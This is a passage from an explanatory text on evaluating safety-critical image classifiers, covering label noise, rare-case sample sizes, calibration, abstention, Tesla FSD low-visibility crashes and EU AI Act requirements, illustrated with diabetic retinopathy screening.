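Test results apply only to the kinds of patients and images in the test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested a system on patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The trial excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph and people already diagnosed with severe or proliferative disease. People with that diagnosis already need a specialist,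 but excluding them probably left few of the most dangerous cases in the trial.

Tests on stored images also don't show how conditions in a clinic affect a classifier. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, and found that several local conditions affected the system's performance.

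### Wrong labels in the test set

Take two classes, a true error rate e, and label errors that occur at rate η independently of the classifier's errors. Then

measured error = e × (1 − η) + (1 − e) × η

If a classifier's true error rate is 1% and 3.3% of the test labels are wrong, the average in the 2021 audit of ten test sets, its measured error is 0.01 × 0.967 + 0.99 × 0.033, or 4.2%. The first term comes from errors on correctly labelled cases, and the second from correct answers on mislabelled ones. Halving the true error rate would lower the measured error only to 3.8%.

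Solving the formula for e gives a correction, (measured error − η)/(1 − 2η), but the result depends heavily on the noise rate η. For a measured error of 4.23%, the true error rate is 1.8% if η is 2.5%, but 0.25% if η is 4%. Rechecking labels is more reliable. In a test of 10,000 cases, the classifier would disagree with 423 labels, and experts reviewing those cases would find 97 of its 100 errors.

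Wrong labels can instead hide a classifier's errors when the two match. Suppose 3.3% of the labels are wrong and a classifier has a true error rate of 1%. If all its errors match wrong labels, its measured error is 3.3% − 1% = 2.3%. A classifier that reproduced every label error would have a true error rate of 3.3% but a measured error of zero, so it would score better than the first. Experts who review only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree would find none of these errors, so they also need to regrade a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

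### How many harmful cases a test needs

If a classifier misses none of n independent harmful cases in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate p, which gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n, and −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. If the classifier misses one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 4,700 cases.

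These must all be cases in which a miss would do harm, such as eyes with proliferative disease. At the rate in Krause and colleagues' data, a clinic would have to photograph about 340,000 eyes to find 3,000 cases. It could use cases from other hospitals, but the result would be weaker evidence of how the classifier performs with the clinic's own cameras and patients.

A good classifier can fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 3,000 cases without a miss. The clinic can collect more cases and allow a few misses, or it can accept a looser limit and send more patients to human graders. With no misses in 300 cases, the clinic could claim a miss rate below 1%.

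Very low limits on the miss rate also require very accurate labels. If three of 3,000 eyes labelled "proliferative" are healthy, a perfect classifier will have a measured miss rate of 0.1%. Experts should therefore re-examine every apparent miss, under rules the clinic wrote before the test.

### A better average with more dangerous errors

Average accuracy can rise while the classifier gets worse at finding a rare, dangerous class. In this invented example, a clinic compares its current classifier with an update:

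| True class | Photographs | Current version correct | Update correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild | 9,000 | 8,460 (94%) | 8,730 (97%) |
| Moderate or severe | 900 | 810 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| Proliferative | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,360 (93.6%) | 9,600 (96.0%) |

The update raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points but increases the number of missed proliferative cases from 10 to 40. It makes 270 fewer errors on the other classes, so despite the 30 extra misses it is better if missing a proliferative case does less than nine times as much harm as another error, and only then. A clinic that had written down its view of the harms in the first step would reject the update.

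Co-teaching's failure on severe retinopathy, described earlier, shows that overall accuracy can hide such errors on real data too.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 80%. To check this, testers group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The numbers in this example are invented:

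| Average confidence | Clear photographs | Correct | Blurred photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 564 (94%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 300 | 165 (55%) |
| 60% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For the clear photographs it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 percentage points, and for the blurred ones it is 19. Blur lowers accuracy by 18 points, from 82.4% to 64.5%, but lowers average confidence by only 3.5 points.

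A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 12% of patients have a disease, a classifier that predicts a 12% chance of disease for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the patients who have the disease from those who don't.

Label noise distorts both a classifier's calibration and the measurement of that calibration. A network that learns the label frequencies without memorising individual labels is underconfident. If 10% of training labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, its confidence is 90% even when the true class is certain. A network that memorises its labels usually becomes overconfident. Wrong test labels make a well-calibrated classifier look overconfident. If 3.3% of test labels are wrong, answers that are right 99% of the time match the label only 95.8% of the time, and a developer who lowered the classifier's confidence to match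 would make its calibration worse.

The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax function. With T = 2, the eye scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "none" falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The developer chooses T on held-out examples, so a value that suits clear photographs may not suit blurred ones. With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

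### Declining to answer

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the harm of abstaining. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as sending the photograph to a human grader, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in 20, which means a confidence above 95%. This threshold is reliable only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated.

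Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers, as with the clear photographs in the table above:

- If the classifier answers everything, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 17.6%.
- If it declines the least confident group, coverage is 90% and the error rate is 14.0%.
- If it answers only the most confident group, coverage is 60% and the error rate is 6.0%.

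On the blurred photographs, the last rule has a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 20%. A clinic that had tested the rule only on clear photographs would expect an error rate less than a third as high. A test report should therefore give coverage and error rate separately for each condition and class.

An input check can reject a photograph before the classifier processes it, for example because a separate program detects too much blur. The check does not rely on the classifier's confidence, but it may reject photographs that the classifier would have classified correctly, or accept photographs damaged in ways that the check's developers did not foresee.

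*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine designs that add such safeguards to classifiers of images and tables. The designs' main effect was to turn most of the wrong answers into refusals rather than correct answers. Processing the inputs first suited systems that can tolerate many refusals. Recovery blocks, which try an alternative when the first result fails a check, were better where accuracy mattered most.

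A second classifier is a useful fallback only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Khokhar and colleagues measure this by the double fault, the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. If two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of cases, their double fault is 0.25% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors coincide. Training both on the same wrong labels raises the double fault towards 5%.

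The evidence that abstention works on corrupted inputs is mixed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Calibration worsened as corruption became more severe, and temperature scaling on clean data did not prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best under corruption. In the RetinaGuard experiments described earlier, the model's estimate of its own risk fell under severe blur, so a threshold on that estimate would have let more bad answers through.

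A person must also handle every case the classifier refuses. At 60% coverage, a clinic with 200 patients a day needs 80 human gradings a day. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a retrospective evaluation of Scottish eye screening over 11 years, in which a deep learning system could have reduced manual grading to about 44% of screening episodes while detecting 96.6% of observable disease. Human graders can take hours or days over a refused photograph, but a driver may have only seconds to take over from a car.

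### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating it since October 2024.

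NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, and names glare and airborne obscurants among the conditions that impaired the cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the system that detects degraded camera visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

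Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting. The agency does not link these crash labels to the training of FSD, but a company must identify failures reliably to count them accurately.

NHTSA upgraded its investigation into Tesla FSD in low visibility to an engineering analysis in March 2026. At that point it had raised concerns but had not found a defect. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

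In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

An acceptance test should measure the distance at which the classifier recognises an object and how early the input check alerts the driver. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 109 metres to stop: 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 64 metres while braking hard. If fog reduces the classification distance to 80 metres, the car cannot stop in time for a stationary object, however accurate the classification is. An alert two seconds before impact leaves only 60 metres, which is also too short. A test of the input check should therefore count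 late warnings as misses.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Under the amended text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage how they label and clean their data. Training, validation and test sets must suit the system's purpose, represent the people it will affect, and be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The Act's recitals extend the demand for error-free data to the labels.

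According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the developer measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Developers must limit harmful feedback in systems that keep learning after release, which could include a classifier that adapts to incoming images.

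Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the new requirements start to apply to it does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The Commission can limit the requirements where a product law protects people equally well. Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to road vehicles and some other products, but vehicle law is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later.

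Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows the official harmonised standards. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. They include keeping test data independent of training data, using data from patients who represent the intended population, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release.

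In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars. It extends two older standards, one on faults in electronics and software and one on hazards that arise without any fault, such as the sun blinding a camera. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage their datasets from specification to maintenance, and present an argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough.

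None of these documents sets a maximum share of wrong labels, a minimum number of test cases, a maximum miss rate or a required accuracy at a given level of blur or fog. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act does not clearly define accuracy and robustness. A single number for all uses would make little sense, since a missed cancer does far more harm than a misfiled invoice, but developers have to choose their own limits. Article 15 leaves unclear whether the developer of the updated eye classifier could declare its average accuracy of 96% without mentioning its 60% accuracy on proliferative disease.

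### Monitoring after release

Cameras age, patient populations change and developers release updates, so the results of an acceptance test gradually go out of date. Missed cases are the hardest errors to notice, because nobody re-examines a patient classified as healthy.

Grading a random sample of negative results lets a screening programme estimate how many cases its classifier misses. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of 20,258 consecutive English screening episodes, which found that automated systems could replace the first human grader at reasonable cost, with people grading every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. A programme with 50,000 negative results a year would then review 5,000 of them. If graders found four missed cases, the estimated total would be about 40, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 102. If the programme had correctly flagged another 1,960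 diseased patients, its estimated miss rate would be 40/2,000, or 2%. Because the interval is wide, the programme should also sample more heavily from clinics with a new camera and from photographs close to the refusal threshold.

The clinic can watch for some warning signs without labels. For each camera, it can track the share of photographs that the system refuses and the share that the system flags as diseased. If the system normally flags 12% of 1,000 patients a month, chance alone moves that share by about one percentage point, so a fall to 8% after a new camera arrives is too large to ignore. The patients may just be healthier, so graders should check a sample before anyone changes the threshold.

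Before release, the clinic should decide what will make it stop using the classifier, such as two confirmed misses of proliferative disease in a month, and who can order the stop. It also needs to store each photograph with the classifier's answer and confidence, the software version and the eventual diagnosis, so that it can find every similar case after a failure. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

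Any change to the camera, the classifier or the threshold calls for a new test of the conditions it could affect. The test cases should also be new, because developers who have studied the old failures may have fixed only those.
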